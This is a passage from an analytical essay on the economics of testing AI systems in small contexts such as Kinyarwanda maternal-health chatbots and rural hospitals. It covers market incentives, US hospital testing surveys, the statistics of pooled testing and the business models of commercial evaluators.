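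A software company can also copy its best version for almost nothing. *Screening in digital monopolies* (Dall'Ara and Sartori, 2026) models a seller whose costs depend only on the best version it makes. Society would do best if everyone got that version and the seller kept improving it until the cost of a further improvement equalled its average value across all buyers. A monopolist stops improving it sooner, and may also sell deliberately weakened versions to buyers who would pay less. Competition worsens this underinvestment, but more buyers get the undamaged product.

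Their model ranks all versions on a single scale of quality, so it doesn't cover a system that is excellent in English and poor in Zulu. It helps explain why a clinic with little money gets a weaker system, but it is less useful for explaining why nobody tests the stronger system in the clinic's language.

### Groups too small to attract a product

Fixed costs can also prevent a product from existing. Someone in Fargo, North Dakota, who wants Afghan food can get it only if enough of her neighbours want it too, because a restaurant has bills to pay however few people eat there. *Preference Externalities* (Waldfogel, 1999) uses this example to introduce a study of 246 US radio markets. The number of stations aimed at Black listeners rose with the local Black population but not with the white population, and may even have fallen as the white population grew. The pattern was similar for Hispanic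 and non-Hispanic listeners.

On this reasoning, another hundred million English-speaking users would give a developer more reason to test its model in English but not in Kinyarwanda. The comparison with radio is imperfect because a radio station serves one audience, while the same AI model can serve both groups. Money from English speakers therefore also pays for the model that Rwandans use, so Waldfogel's result applies better to tests than to models.

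When one group grows, another can even lose a product it already has. In one of Waldfogel's examples, a fruit seller needs ten customers to stay in business. Five people will only eat apples, and five prefer bananas but will settle for apples, so the apple seller survives. Then five people arrive who will only eat bananas. A banana seller can now attract ten customers, and the apple seller is left with five and has to close. Something similar could happen to a shared test of medical Spanish. If Mexican hospitals became numerous enough to fund their own test, they might stop supporting the shared one, leaving Chilean clinics without a test.

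Waldfogel expected satellites and the internet to help small groups by pooling people who live far apart. This should work for a language such as Swahili, whose speakers in several countries could use the same test. Pooling works less well when the context is small because of local rules or paperwork.

Not every missing test should exist. Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014) point out in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities* that a small group's narrower choice does not by itself prove that the market is biased against it. If only 25 deployers wanted the clinical test, their combined benefit would be $150,000, so the $165,000 version would not be worth building, but a $112,500 version that tests three models a year would be.

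Berry and colleagues looked for bias in radio by estimating how much a planner would have to value each group's listeners for the actual mix of stations to be the best possible. They found that the planner would have to value a white listener two to three times as much as a Black listener. No comparable estimate exists for AI evaluations, and one would be hard to produce without knowing what deployers would pay for them.

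### Quality that buyers cannot judge

Deployers often can't judge quality at all, although the discussion so far has assumed they know what it is worth to them, even if they can't get a developer to pay for it. Buyers can judge a shirt before they buy it and a meal after they eat it, but they can't judge the quality of a credence good even after using it. Car repairs are an example, because a driver whose car now works may never find out whether it needed the new part.

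*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes AI capabilities as a credence good, meaning one whose quality buyers can't readily judge even after using it, and benchmark scores as a stand-in for those capabilities. The description fits some uses better than others. A nurse can check an AI summary against the notes it came from. But if a chatbot tells a pregnant woman that her headache can wait, and she recovers, neither she nor the health worker will learn that the advice was dangerous. Michigan found out how many sepsis cases its software had missed only by going back through its patient records.

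When buyers can't see quality, they won't pay extra for it, so a developer that improves its advice in Kinyarwanda earns no more than one that doesn't. A trusted test would let buyers see the improvement. The developer with the best product would have the most to gain from such a test, but paying for it would make sense only if the gain exceeded the cost.

Average scores are an especially poor guide to quality when mistakes are expensive. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the value of using a system on a given task as

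value = 1 − error / q

where q is high if mistakes are cheap to correct. With an error of 0.05, the user loses 5% of the value when q is 1 and half of it when q is 0.1. In an extension of the model, users who face costly or irreversible mistakes care most about rare, extreme failures, while users who can fix mistakes easily care mainly about average performance. A copywriter and a midwife could therefore look at the same two systems and reasonably choose different ones. A leaderboard that reports only averages would be useful to the copywriter and could mislead the midwife.

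Relying on benchmark scores may also distort what developers work on. Dave and colleagues built a simulation with six developers and 51 types of consumer, in which benchmarks gave more weight to reasoning and coding than consumers did. Developers that followed the scores invested in a different mix of abilities from the one consumers needed. Keeping test items private narrowed the gap between scores and consumer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The simulation is weak evidence about the real market because Dave and colleagues built the mismatch between benchmarks and needs into it, and they present it as a way to generate hypotheses.

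### Can a developer gain by not knowing?

Developers may neglect a small context because testing it would cost more than it would earn them. More troublingly, they might not want to know how their products perform there, even if testing were free.

Suppose a chatbot has a serious fault in Kinyarwanda that would cost $50,000 to fix. If the fault becomes public, the developer loses all 40 customers and the $200,000 of profit they would have brought. If an outsider has a 10% chance of discovering the fault, leaving it alone costs the developer $20,000 on average, less than the repair. The two costs are equal when the chance of discovery is 25%. Above that, finding and fixing the fault first is cheaper.

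A developer that doesn't want to fix a fault may still have no reason to avoid learning about it. If a test is free and the developer can ignore the result, running it can't leave the developer worse off. A developer may benefit from not knowing, however, when knowing about a fault would create obligations. For example, a court may treat a company more harshly for hiding a known defect than for missing one, or a customer may ask directly whether the developer has found any problems. Engineers who have seen the results may also leak them or insist on a repair.

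Rules that punish only known faults can therefore discourage developers from testing, while outside testing encourages them to test by making faults more likely to be discovered. The Epic case is consistent with the effect of outside testing, since the company released its much better second sepsis model in 2022, the year after Michigan published its results. The timing doesn't prove that Michigan's results led to the new model, and nothing in the published studies suggests that Epic had avoided testing on purpose. Outsiders can't tell from the absence of a test whether a developer wanted to avoid finding faults or just to save money.

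When a test costs $97,500 and earns back $20,000, even a developer with an excellent product has no commercial reason to run it, so a ministry can't conclude anything from a lack of published results. If testing were cheap, developers with good products would publish their results, and buyers would become suspicious of those that didn't.

### Why developers sometimes do pay

This explanation holds only if a test does little for the developer that pays for it, and there are good reasons to doubt that. Daniel and colleagues point out that a benchmark can improve a product as well as measure it. Software can now use a benchmark to search for changes to an AI system's instructions or workflow that raise its score, without retraining the underlying model. Without a benchmark, the software cannot measure which changes help. Daniel and colleagues give the example of a pest-recognition model trained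 on European or North American images, which would misidentify insects on Colombian coffee without anyone noticing.

If the test made the chatbot good enough to win 20 more customers rather than four, the developer would earn $100,000, just enough to cover the $97,500 cost. A start-up in Santiago whose whole business is reading Chilean medical records would have a strong reason to test its product, and might well pay on those terms.

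However, a company that gains from having a test to optimise for also has a reason to keep that test from its rivals. This argument therefore explains private tests, of which AI companies already run many, better than it explains tests that a clinic can inspect. Daniel and colleagues hope that companies will publish their internal benchmarks in return for recognition and access to others' benchmarks. That may work for a test that no longer gives its owner much of an advantage.

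Reputation is another motive. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) criticises benchmark culture, but it also shows how much developers gain from it. A model that beats the previous record attracts downloads, citations and public trust. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from experts, and featured the results when it announced its o3 model in late 2024. Few customers need research-level mathematics, so sales to mathematicians can't explain the spending. Developers will evidently pay for expensive, expert-written tests in a tiny field if a high score impresses people outside it.

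A high score on a test of Rwandan maternal health might impress a health ministry or a donor, but it is less likely to attract press coverage than a high score on FrontierMath. FrontierMath also shows a drawback of developer funding. OpenAI and Epoch AI kept OpenAI's funding of the benchmark secret until the o3 announcement, and OpenAI's commitment not to train on the problems was only verbal.

Large emerging markets are probably the best commercial reason to test in languages other than English. In November 2025 OpenAI introduced IndQA, a benchmark of 2,278 questions about Indian culture and everyday life, built with 261 experts. It covers 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. OpenAI said it started with India partly because India was ChatGPT's second-largest market. IndQA is a counterexample to the claim that developers pay only for tests in English.

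IndQA also supports Waldfogel's point about group size. Each of the Indian languages it covers has more than 30 million speakers in India. Bodo, an official language with about 1.5 million speakers, is not included. The benchmark's ten subjects include food, history, religion and sport, but not health. A clinic checking whether a chatbot gives sound advice in Telugu would learn something from IndQA about how well the model handles the language and culture, but it would still need to test the medical advice separately.

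OpenAI built HealthBench, a medical benchmark, with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Health care is an enormous market, so a general medical test makes commercial sense. Dey and colleagues found with their Indian chatbot that such a test can match a deployer's subject without matching its setting. The two benchmarks show that developers will pay for tests that cover a large region or profession. A small deployment context usually combines a particular language, profession and set of local rules, and each added condition shrinks the market.

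A leading developer could easily pay $97,500 for any single context out of its marketing budget. Spread over Rwanda's 60,000 or so community health workers, that comes to $1.63 each for five years of testing. But 100 languages and ten professional fields make 1,000 contexts, which would cost $97.5 million to test. If each test earned back $20,000, the developer would lose $77.5 million. It would also have to find experts in every combination of language and field, and many combinations have very few. A developer can afford to test some contexts at a loss, and will probably choose them for their publicity value.

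### Does general progress make local tests unnecessary?

A developer might also say that its spending on general improvement helps small contexts. A model that gets better at medicine and translation will usually get better at answering medical questions in Kinyarwanda, even if nobody has paid to test it on them. Most of the models in the Rwandan study already did nearly as well in Kinyarwanda as in English.

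Other results from 2026 suggest that progress reaches small groups unevenly. Ashungafac and colleagues found that speech recognition still does badly on African conversations that mix languages. *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing* (2026) found that even a leading cloud model gave worse answers to people who write in a non-standard register, or style of wording. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar gaps in translation, question answering and conversation for speakers of non-standard dialects. The studies it cites date from 2021 to 2025, so they are better evidence that the gap was widespread than of its current size.

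Small deployers also don't always use the best models. *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing* examines services that save money by sending weaker models the queries that look simple. These services tended to send non-standard wording to the weaker models, so the people whom the models already served worst were more likely to get a weaker one. On the benchmark used, the routing did not cause a significant further loss of quality, and most of the harm came from bias in the models. But the weakest model in the study was small enough to run on a phone. A health worker with a poor internet connection might depend on a model like that, and improvements in the best cloud models may take a while to reach her.

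General improvement in models weakens the case for an expensive local test. If better models reduced the value of the clinical test to each deployer from $6,000 to $2,000, the total benefit would be $80,000. The $165,000 version would no longer be worth building, but the $57,500 version, with model-drafted questions and mostly AI grading, still would be if its results were reliable. The developer's decision would change less because the developer already had little reason to pay.

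### What the Orphan Drug Act did for rare diseases

Drug companies face a similar problem with rare diseases. Developing a drug is expensive even when few people need it, so companies tend to neglect these diseases. In 1983 the United States passed the Orphan Drug Act to change this. It covers diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans, and more common ones if a company could not expect to recover its costs from US sales.

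The Orphan Drug Act offers research grants and tax credits, but Arno, Bonuck and Davis (1995), in *Rare Diseases Drug Development and AIDS*, describe seven years of exclusive marketing rights as its most powerful incentive. Only the first company to win a licence for a drug gets these rights. In the ten years before the Act, companies developed ten drugs for rare diseases without government support. In the ten years after it, the government granted orphan status to 513 drugs and licensed 87 of them. The comparison somewhat overstates the Act's effect, because the earlier figure leaves out drugs that had government support.

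Some evidence suggests that patients also benefited. Lichtenberg and Waldfogel, in *Does Misery Love Company* (2009), found that people with common diseases had an advantage both before and after the Act, because a larger market attracts more drugs. But the Act seems to have reduced this advantage. Drug use and lifespans increased more for conditions where orphan drugs were widely used than for others. Medical science was also advancing during these years, so the Act may not explain all of the improvement.

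The exclusive rights also led to very high prices. According to a critique published by the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, "orphan" growth hormone drugs cost up to $30,000 per patient a year in the early 1990s. One of them, Genentech's Protropin, had US sales of $157 million in 1990. The critique also accuses companies of "salami slicing", or dividing the market for a common drug into pieces small enough to qualify.

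Exclusive rights could, in theory, fund the clinical test too. An organisation with the sole right to sell access could charge each of the 40 deployers $5,000 and collect $200,000, more than the $165,000 cost. But deployers rarely value a test equally. Suppose half would pay $10,000 and half $2,000, so that the total benefit is still $240,000. The seller would earn the most by charging $10,000, again collecting $200,000, but the other 20 deployers would go without the test even though sharing it with them would cost almost nothing.

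Test results are also much easier to copy than drugs, which take a factory to make. A hospital that has paid for a test can tell its neighbour in one sentence which model did best. A popular benchmark also stays useful for only 2.6 years on average, by the estimate that Wu and colleagues cite, while a drug can stay the same for the seven years of exclusivity that the Orphan Drug Act grants. The same exclusive right for tests would last longer than many of them stay useful.

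Giving the exclusive right to an AI *product* instead would follow the Act more closely, but if only one company could sell maternal-health chatbots in Rwanda, for example, the ministry could not switch to a competitor. Spence's argument gives little reason to expect that company to look after the quality of its advice.

The biggest difference is that a drug company must run clinical trials before it can sell a drug in the United States. The Act increases the reward for passing this compulsory test. A developer can usually sell a chatbot without showing that it works in Kinyarwanda, so extra profit from sales would not by itself lead the developer to test it.

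Grants and tax credits are easier to transfer to evaluations because they reduce the cost without excluding anyone, but they would have to be generous. The Act's original tax credit covered half the cost of clinical trials. The same credit would reduce the developer's cost from $97,500 to $48,750, still well above the $20,000 it expects to earn. Only a subsidy of at least $77,500, or 79% of the cost, would change its decision. A funder paying that much could reasonably require the developer to publish the results. It would also have to guard against a company presenting one test of medical Spanish as a dozen national ones and collecting a subsidy for each.

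## What deployers test themselves, and how small ones can share the cost

Deployers such as hospitals and ministries have a stronger reason than developers to test a product in a small context. The developer gains little from testing there, but the deployer has to deal with the product's mistakes. The best evidence on whether deployers run such tests comes from US hospitals. Since 2023, the American Hospital Association has surveyed them about predictive models, which estimate, for example, a patient's risk of developing sepsis or missing an appointment.

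### What US hospitals report

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers in a January 2025 *Health Affairs* study. Of 2,425 hospitals, 65% used predictive models, as McDill (2025) reports in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*. Among these users, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on their own data, but only 44% had tested them for bias, that is, whether a model works worse for some groups of patients than for others. About 40% of all the hospitals therefore both used a model and tested its accuracy, though some accounts, including that of Bielick and colleagues, wrongly apply the 61% and 44% to all 2,425.

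Hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had higher profit margins, belonged to a multi-hospital system or had built their own models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Nong and colleagues think hospitals that build models test more because building and testing take similar skills. If so, the hospitals that buy a finished product are also the least able to check it. About a quarter of the hospitals using predictive models relied entirely on those from the company that supplied their patient-record software.

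In the 2024 survey, 82% of hospitals with predictive models had tested at least some of them for accuracy and 74% had tested at least some for bias, barely up from 80% and 73% in 2023. Nong's lower figures of 61% and 44% almost certainly count only hospitals that had tested most or all of their models, so most of the apparent jump to the 2024 figures comes from a looser definition. Hospitals that tested were covering more of their models in 2024. On the stricter measure, *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy testing rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and bias testing from 45% to 57%.

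Figures for the same year and measure can differ. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the 2024 survey and puts accuracy testing at 66% and bias testing at 53%. Its figures include hospitals that used predictive models only outside their patient-record systems. These hospitals were about a tenth of all users and probably tested less. The paper also covers monitoring after installation. About 47% of hospitals did all three checks on most or all of their models, while 33% did none of them that consistently.

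Between the two surveys, the share of hospitals testing most or all of their models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among those that belong to a system, but fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals.

The true rates of testing are probably lower than these figures, because hospitals reported on themselves and nobody checked their answers. One person, usually the chief information officer, answers for the whole hospital. Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1% in 2023 to 17% in 2024, and a respondent who doesn't know who built a model may not know whether anyone tested it.

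The question also let a hospital count a model as tested if someone had evaluated it on data from the hospital "or health system". A 25-bed hospital could therefore say yes because its parent organisation had tested the model in a city 100 miles away. Epic's first sepsis model performed very differently across nine hospitals, so that test might be a poor guide to how well the model works at the smaller hospital.

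Only 51% of hospitals answered the 2024 survey, and Huang and colleagues found that those that didn't were more often small, rural and independent. Researchers corrected for this by giving extra weight to the small rural hospitals that responded, but this works only if those hospitals resemble the ones that didn't. They may not, because a hospital without staff free to fill in a survey may well have no staff free to test a model.

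The testing questions covered only predictive models. By 2024, 32% of hospitals were using generative AI, such as software that drafts notes, inside their record systems. Among hospitals that used predictive models but did none of the three checks consistently, the figure was 28%. The surveys give no direct evidence on whether anyone had tested the note-writing software.

### Testing costs much less than installation

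Mark Sendak, who develops AI tools at Duke University's health system, told the US Senate Finance Committee that most American health care organisations have very thin or negative margins and depend entirely on their record-software vendors for technical expertise (Sendak, 2024, *Written Testimony*). He did not say what a local test costs, and published figures are rare.

The large sums people quote are for installing a model. Sendak, Gulamali and Balu (2024), in *Comment on "The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending"*, cite their team's 2017 estimate of nearly $220,000 to implement a single model at a single institution. Hospitals customise their record systems heavily, so staff have to reorganise the data before a model can use it. The comment puts the cost of repeating the work in every US hospital at nearly $40 million. At $220,000 each, that would pay for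 only about 180 hospitals, and the comment doesn't explain the discrepancy.

A similar estimate from Stanford University puts the cost of integrating one model at over $200,000. Ferrum Health's *Explore your AI Deployment Cost* uses a figure of $202,000 and credits it to the journal *NEJM Catalyst*. Ferrum sells software that it says integrates a model for $44,250, so it benefits from making the usual cost look high. Both estimates cover integration, and neither shows what a hospital would pay for testing alone.

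Stanford staff have documented the cost of testing in unusual detail. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes audits in primary care, a cancer ward and general hospital medicine. The audits tested two models, one from Epic and one built at Stanford, that flagged patients who might benefit from a conversation about their wishes for care near the end of life. The team asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if particular patients died within a set period, then checked the models' flags against their answers.

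On the cancer ward, Epic's model flagged 27% of the patients the clinicians had identified, while Stanford's flagged 89%. But Stanford's model also flagged 75% of all patients, compared with 21% for Epic's, so staff with little time for these conversations might still have preferred Epic's. A hospital could not have made that choice from the developers' published scores.

The audits took 115 hours of staff time on average, and repeating them without rewriting code and presentations would take an estimated 75 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $7,500 to $11,500, or 3 to 5% of the $220,000 installation estimate. The hours were spread over 8 to 10 months, mostly because everyone involved had other work.

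Little of this time went on medical judgment. In primary care, the audit took 145 hours, but the clinicians needed only about 6 hours to give their answers. The team spent 51 hours recruiting them and organising a reward scheme involving chocolate, and another 66 hours working out the sample size and analysing the data.

A small hospital would probably need longer than Stanford, which already kept its patient data in a standard format and whose team included people with permission to extract Epic's predictions. An audit is also only part of the testing Sendak recommends. In written answers printed in the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), he says a hospital should test a tool on past records, then run it in a "silent trial", where it makes live predictions that clinicians don't use. A hospital that adopts the tool should keep monitoring it.

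*Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes Stanford's full review, which goes further. A team that includes clinicians, data scientists, financial analysts and ethicists simulates whether staff have time to act on a model's alerts, projects the costs, and asks patients and clinicians about ethical concerns. Of the first six tools the team assessed, two had moved into planning and implementation. The simulation is particularly useful for a small hospital, because an accurate alert doesn't help if the only nurse on duty can't respond to it.

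In *Facilitating Responsible Governance of Healthcare AI Tools* (2024), Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor who takes part in these reviews, told the same Senate committee that Stanford finds risks with "just a small investment of effort". Stanford's hospitals and clinics care for more than a million patients a year, so the effort is small relative to the benefit. Callahan and colleagues offer their templates and software to other hospitals, which saves some design work, but a hospital without a data scientist still has nobody to run the simulation.

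Hiring a data scientist to test models is hard to justify. Suppose a hospital tests two models a year, at 75 hours each. That is 150 hours of work, less than a tenth of a full-time job. If a data scientist costs $150,000 a year and does no other work, each test costs $75,000. Thirteen such hospitals could share one full-time data scientist for about $11,500 each a year. Sendak makes the same point about technical infrastructure, which has a fixed cost that large organisations can spread over many AI tools.

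### Thirty cases a year are too few

Money cannot give a small hospital more patients. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a model catches. If a hospital measures a sensitivity of p on n true cases, the 95% margin of error is approximately

**margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)**

Suppose 30 patients develop sepsis in a year and the model catches 24 of them, so p is 0.8. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.16 / 30), or about 14 percentage points. The true sensitivity could reasonably be anywhere between 66% and 94%, which covers both a poor model and an excellent one. Pooling 300 cases from ten such hospitals would reduce the margin to about 4.5 points. A hospital working alone would need about 246 cases to reduce it to 5 points, which would take more than eight years at 30 cases a year.

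False alarms are easier to measure because most patients don't have sepsis. At the 7% rate in the Michigan study, a hospital with 30 cases would have about 400 patients without sepsis. If the model raised no alarm for 90% of them, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. A small hospital can therefore find out within a year how often a model will give its nurses false alarms, even though it can't tell precisely how many cases the model will miss.

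The formula is unreliable when a model does extremely well or badly on a small sample. If the model catches all 30 cases, the formula gives a margin of zero, which would mean the model never misses a case. An exact calculation, the Clopper-Pearson interval, puts the lower limit at 88%, so the model could still be missing more than one case in ten.

Even Stanford had this problem with smaller groups of patients. On the cancer ward, clinicians identified 22 Hispanic patients whose race was recorded as "Other", and Epic's model caught only 2 of them. The audit team described this 9% as significantly lower than the 27% for all patients, but the exact confidence interval, 1% to 29%, includes 27%. The result is a good reason to collect more cases, but it is weaker evidence of bias than the audit suggests. The team recommends exact intervals for small groups in future work.

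Rural hospitals often have too few patients and specialists to test AI themselves. In *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, Brown and Davis (2025) found only 26 relevant studies from 2010 to April 2025. Half mentioned unreliable or insufficient data, and eight mentioned a lack of data science expertise. None covered generative AI trained, tested or used in a rural setting.

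### What pooling can and cannot fix

Pooling cases across hospitals makes the average more precise, but the average can look good even when the model fails at one hospital. Suppose ten hospitals contribute 30 cases each, and the model catches 85% of cases at nine of them and 35% at the tenth. The pooled sensitivity is 80%, with a margin of error of 4.5 points. If the tenth hospital saw only that figure, it would greatly overestimate how well the model works there.

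Thirty cases are enough to reveal a failure this large. If the tenth hospital catches 10 or 11 of its own 30 cases, its result is far below 80%, even with a margin of error of about 17 points. A sensible consortium would therefore report each hospital's result alongside the pooled one. A hospital's own cases would show whether it was very different from the others, and if it wasn't, the pooled result would give a better estimate.

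Statisticians can also combine the two figures. Suppose the true sensitivity in these hospitals typically differs from the group average by about 10 points, while chance alone typically shifts a 30-case result by about 7.3 points. The weight on a hospital's own result is then

**weight = 10² / (10² + 7.3²) ≈ 0.65**

A hospital that measured 60% in a group averaging 80% would get a combined estimate of 0.65 × 60 + 0.35 × 80, or about 67%. If the hospital had more cases of its own, chance would affect its result less and the estimate would move closer to 60%. The method needs enough hospitals to judge how much they really differ, so it would help a group of three very little.

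Even when hospitals pool their testing, each one still has to choose its own alert threshold. The tests of Epic's second sepsis model showed that each hospital has to look at its own scores to do this.

These limits apply to tests that use real patients. A team testing the maternal-health chatbot can write another hundred questions whenever it needs a more precise result. Sharing such a test mainly spreads the cost of writing the questions and grading the answers.

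### Who does the work, and why members leave

Members of a testing consortium can contribute patient cases, experts' time, money or a mix of these. For a prediction model, each hospital can run the same code on its own records and send a coordinator just two numbers, such as 24 cases caught out of 30.

Pooling only works if everyone counts cases in the same way. If one hospital identifies sepsis from billing codes and another from blood tests, their combined total means very little. Members also have to convert their records to a common format, which is one reason installation was so expensive in the Duke estimate. Pooling therefore saves analysis time but adds some preparation. In Stanford's primary care audit, a coordinator could have taken over most of the 66 hours of calculation and analysis, but hardly any of the 51 hours spent persuading colleagues to help.

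Members also have to decide who sees the results. Publishing them pressures the developer to fix its product, but it also lets non-members use them without sharing the cost. Sendak wants hospitals to publish some of their test results and to tell a third party when a tool's performance changes significantly. That would help patients elsewhere, though a hospital with poor results may fear that the public will blame it rather than the software.

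One compromise is to publish the pooled result and the range across hospitals without naming them, while giving each member its own score. Paying members could also get results for new versions first. Developers keep updating their products, so an old report gradually becomes less useful to a hospital that has stopped contributing.

The members of a shared evaluation often depend most on the one with the least reason to stay. Suppose a large hospital with 300 cases a year joins ten small hospitals with 30 each. Combining the 600 cases reduces the large hospital's margin of error from 4.5 percentage points to 3.2, and each small hospital's from 14 to 3.2. The large hospital gains little precision, yet it probably supplies the data scientists. If the others can't pay for their time, it will need another reason to stay, such as research publications or influence over the developer.

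Small members may leave too. A hospital that switches to another vendor's model no longer needs the group's results, and the other members can't use its new cases. The work may also stop if it depends on one enthusiastic doctor who moves away. A group that tests several vendors' products would lose fewer members to switching, but it would have fewer cases for each product.

### Sharing advice, paperwork or benchmarks

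Pooling cases is the most demanding form of cooperation. Some groups instead share things that are easier to pass on and leave more of the testing to each member.

| Arrangement | What members share | Who tests the AI system | Main cost left to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled hospital test | Case counts and results | Each member, with common code | Coordination and local data work |
| Health AI Partnership | Advice and experience | Each member | The local test |
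| GovAI Coalition | Templates and vendor questions | The vendor or each member | The local test |
| LatamBoard, as proposed | Open benchmarks | Anyone who uses the benchmark | Computing and upkeep |

The Health AI Partnership, which Sendak co-leads, began in 2021. Its staff interview hospital leaders, run workshops on real cases and write guides on questions such as how to compare AI products from different companies. They had done 85 interviews across nearly a dozen health systems by the time of the Duke comment. In February 2024, the partnership was working with twenty organisations.

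Sendak told the senators that guidance of this kind serves the few organisations already adopting AI quickly, while most lack the staff and technology to follow it. For example, a hospital with no staff to run a silent trial gets little help from a guide to running one.

He therefore proposed a national "hub-and-spoke" network, in which experienced hospitals would give technical help and training to less experienced ones. The small hospital would still test the tool on its own patients, but with a hub's help. Several hubs could try different methods at the same time, and if one stopped operating, another could take over.

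Mello wanted shared laboratories to do more of the work. She recommended that Congress fund a network of "AI assurance labs", which could test models for bias for hospitals that lack the resources. But she also thought hospitals would have to do some of the review themselves, because problems can arise from how staff use a tool as well as from the tool itself.

Sendak objects that central testing "does not scale" because thousands of organisations need to check a rapidly growing number of products. His argument is persuasive for alert thresholds and monitoring, which depend on local patients, but local testing at that many organisations also takes a lot of work. If each of the 4,376 general hospitals in the association's main survey spent 75 hours testing one model, the total would be about 328,000 hours, or roughly 164 years of full-time work. Hospitals would waste effort if each discovered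 separately that a model handles missing data badly. A shared lab could catch faults that appear everywhere, leaving hubs to help hospitals with the checks that have to be local. Both the lab and the hubs need outside money, because the hospitals they are meant to help have little to spare.

The GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that the City of San José started in 2023, shares templates among local governments, including AI policies and a fact sheet that vendors fill in to describe their systems. The templates are a cheap way to help a town that has no AI specialist, since the town can ask a vendor good questions without having to devise them. But the vendor may describe tests done elsewhere, in which case the town still doesn't know whether the software can read the town's planning applications.

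Daniel and colleagues propose LatamBoard, where universities, public institutions, professional bodies and companies would publish Latin American benchmarks, with a common method for comparing AI systems. A ministry that lacked the skills to write a medical benchmark could use one from a university.

They think the main obstacle is the "Access Problem", which is that doctors, lawyers and agronomists can judge an answer but lack the technical skills to write a benchmark. They argue that no amount of money or computing will produce enough benchmarks while these experts can't contribute, so the hub needs tools that let them write tests directly. They acknowledge that nobody has solved this yet.

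The problem is real, but money can do more about it than they suggest. A doctor doesn't need to learn to program if a project can pay a programmer to work with her, as the Rwandan team did when it commissioned an app for collecting health workers' questions. Better tools would reduce the number of paid engineering hours, which could make a large difference where a region needs hundreds of benchmarks, but a busy doctor would still have to find time to write and check the questions.

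The recognition that LatamBoard offers may be enough to get a university to contribute a test it has already built for its research. It is less likely to get the university to maintain that test, because correcting a question three years after announcing a benchmark brings little publicity. Daniel and colleagues leave open who would do the maintenance and who would pay for the computing, although most of the cost in the worked budget came after the test was built.

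Daniel and colleagues say that a health benchmark also needs the medical profession's backing before it can influence what hospitals buy, and that the Latin American institutions that could provide this have not yet organised to do so. Until those institutions do, a clinic in Chile could find a free test on LatamBoard and still have to ask its own doctors whether the reference answers are right.

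## Commercial and independent evaluators: who pays the tester

A clinic or ministry that can't test a product itself could rely on an outside evaluator, but someone has to pay the evaluator. Some evaluators publish a free ranking and sell private tests. Others charge the developer whose product they test, or the deployers who use it. Researchers have also proposed a fund that would collect fees from AI companies and hire the evaluators. Who pays affects which contexts get tested and how far buyers can trust the results.

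### Free rankings that sell private tests

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, began as a university research project that ran on grants and donations. Visitors get free access to leading models, and their votes give Arena a large record of which answers people prefer. It sells tests based on this record to AI developers and other companies. According to Sacra, which analyzes companies, customers pay by the number of comparisons, votes and prompts they use. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that customers also get samples of the underlying feedback.

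Arena launched the paid service in September 2025, and by June 2026 its sales were running at $100 million a year, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Customers pay by usage rather than by subscription, so this income could fall quickly. Sacra's *Design Arena* estimates that Design Arena, a similar site, makes about $60 million a year, mostly from a few large customers.

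In a small context, finding someone to buy the votes would be harder than collecting enough of them. Estimating how often people prefer one chatbot to another, to within 5 percentage points, takes about 385 votes. The 101 health workers in the Rwandan study could supply these by voting four times each, but developers have little reason to pay for votes in Kinyarwanda.

Vals AI sells tests that are closer to what a clinic needs. *Investing in Vals*, by a16z, one of the company's investors, says Vals works with experts to turn real tasks into benchmarks, so its legal test checks whether a model can do legal research rather than pass the bar exam. Sacra's *Vals AI* describes the public benchmarks as a way to earn trust and attract buyers, who then negotiate contracts for private tests. Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation* reports that the company recently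 raised $40 million after its revenue grew eightfold.

A company that negotiates every contract is unlikely to pursue a clinic for which a test is worth $6,000. Automation might lower the price. Vals now offers a tool that lets customers build coding benchmarks from their own software repositories, which often contain checks that show whether a program works. Building a benchmark from a clinic's notes would be harder, because they rarely record whether the advice was right.

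Selling tests to the companies in a ranking also creates a conflict of interest. In April 2025, some of Arena's competitors alleged that its partnerships with large developers had helped those developers game the ranking, which Arena denied, according to *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues raise the more general worry that a benchmark's owner might subtly shape it to favour paying clients.

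### When the developer pays

An evaluator can make a local test cheaper for each developer by selling it to several of them. In the earlier example, a developer testing only its own model would spend $97,500 over five years, about $90,000 of it on writing and maintaining the test and $7,500 on grading the model's answers. If eight developers split the $90,000, each would pay $18,750 in total, just under the $20,000 that the developer in the example expected to earn. However, all eight would be selling to the same 40 deployers, so they would often be taking customers from one another. Selling a shared test could work for a widely spoken language or a large profession, but it is unlikely to work for a context with 40 buyers.

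Developers still do most of the testing they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports developers publish about their new models. Developers ran 68% of these evaluations internally, leaving about two outside evaluations per card. The same outside evaluators appeared repeatedly in different developers' cards, and some had received money from developers they helped to assess. The evaluators' funding came from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was more concentrated than chance would explain.

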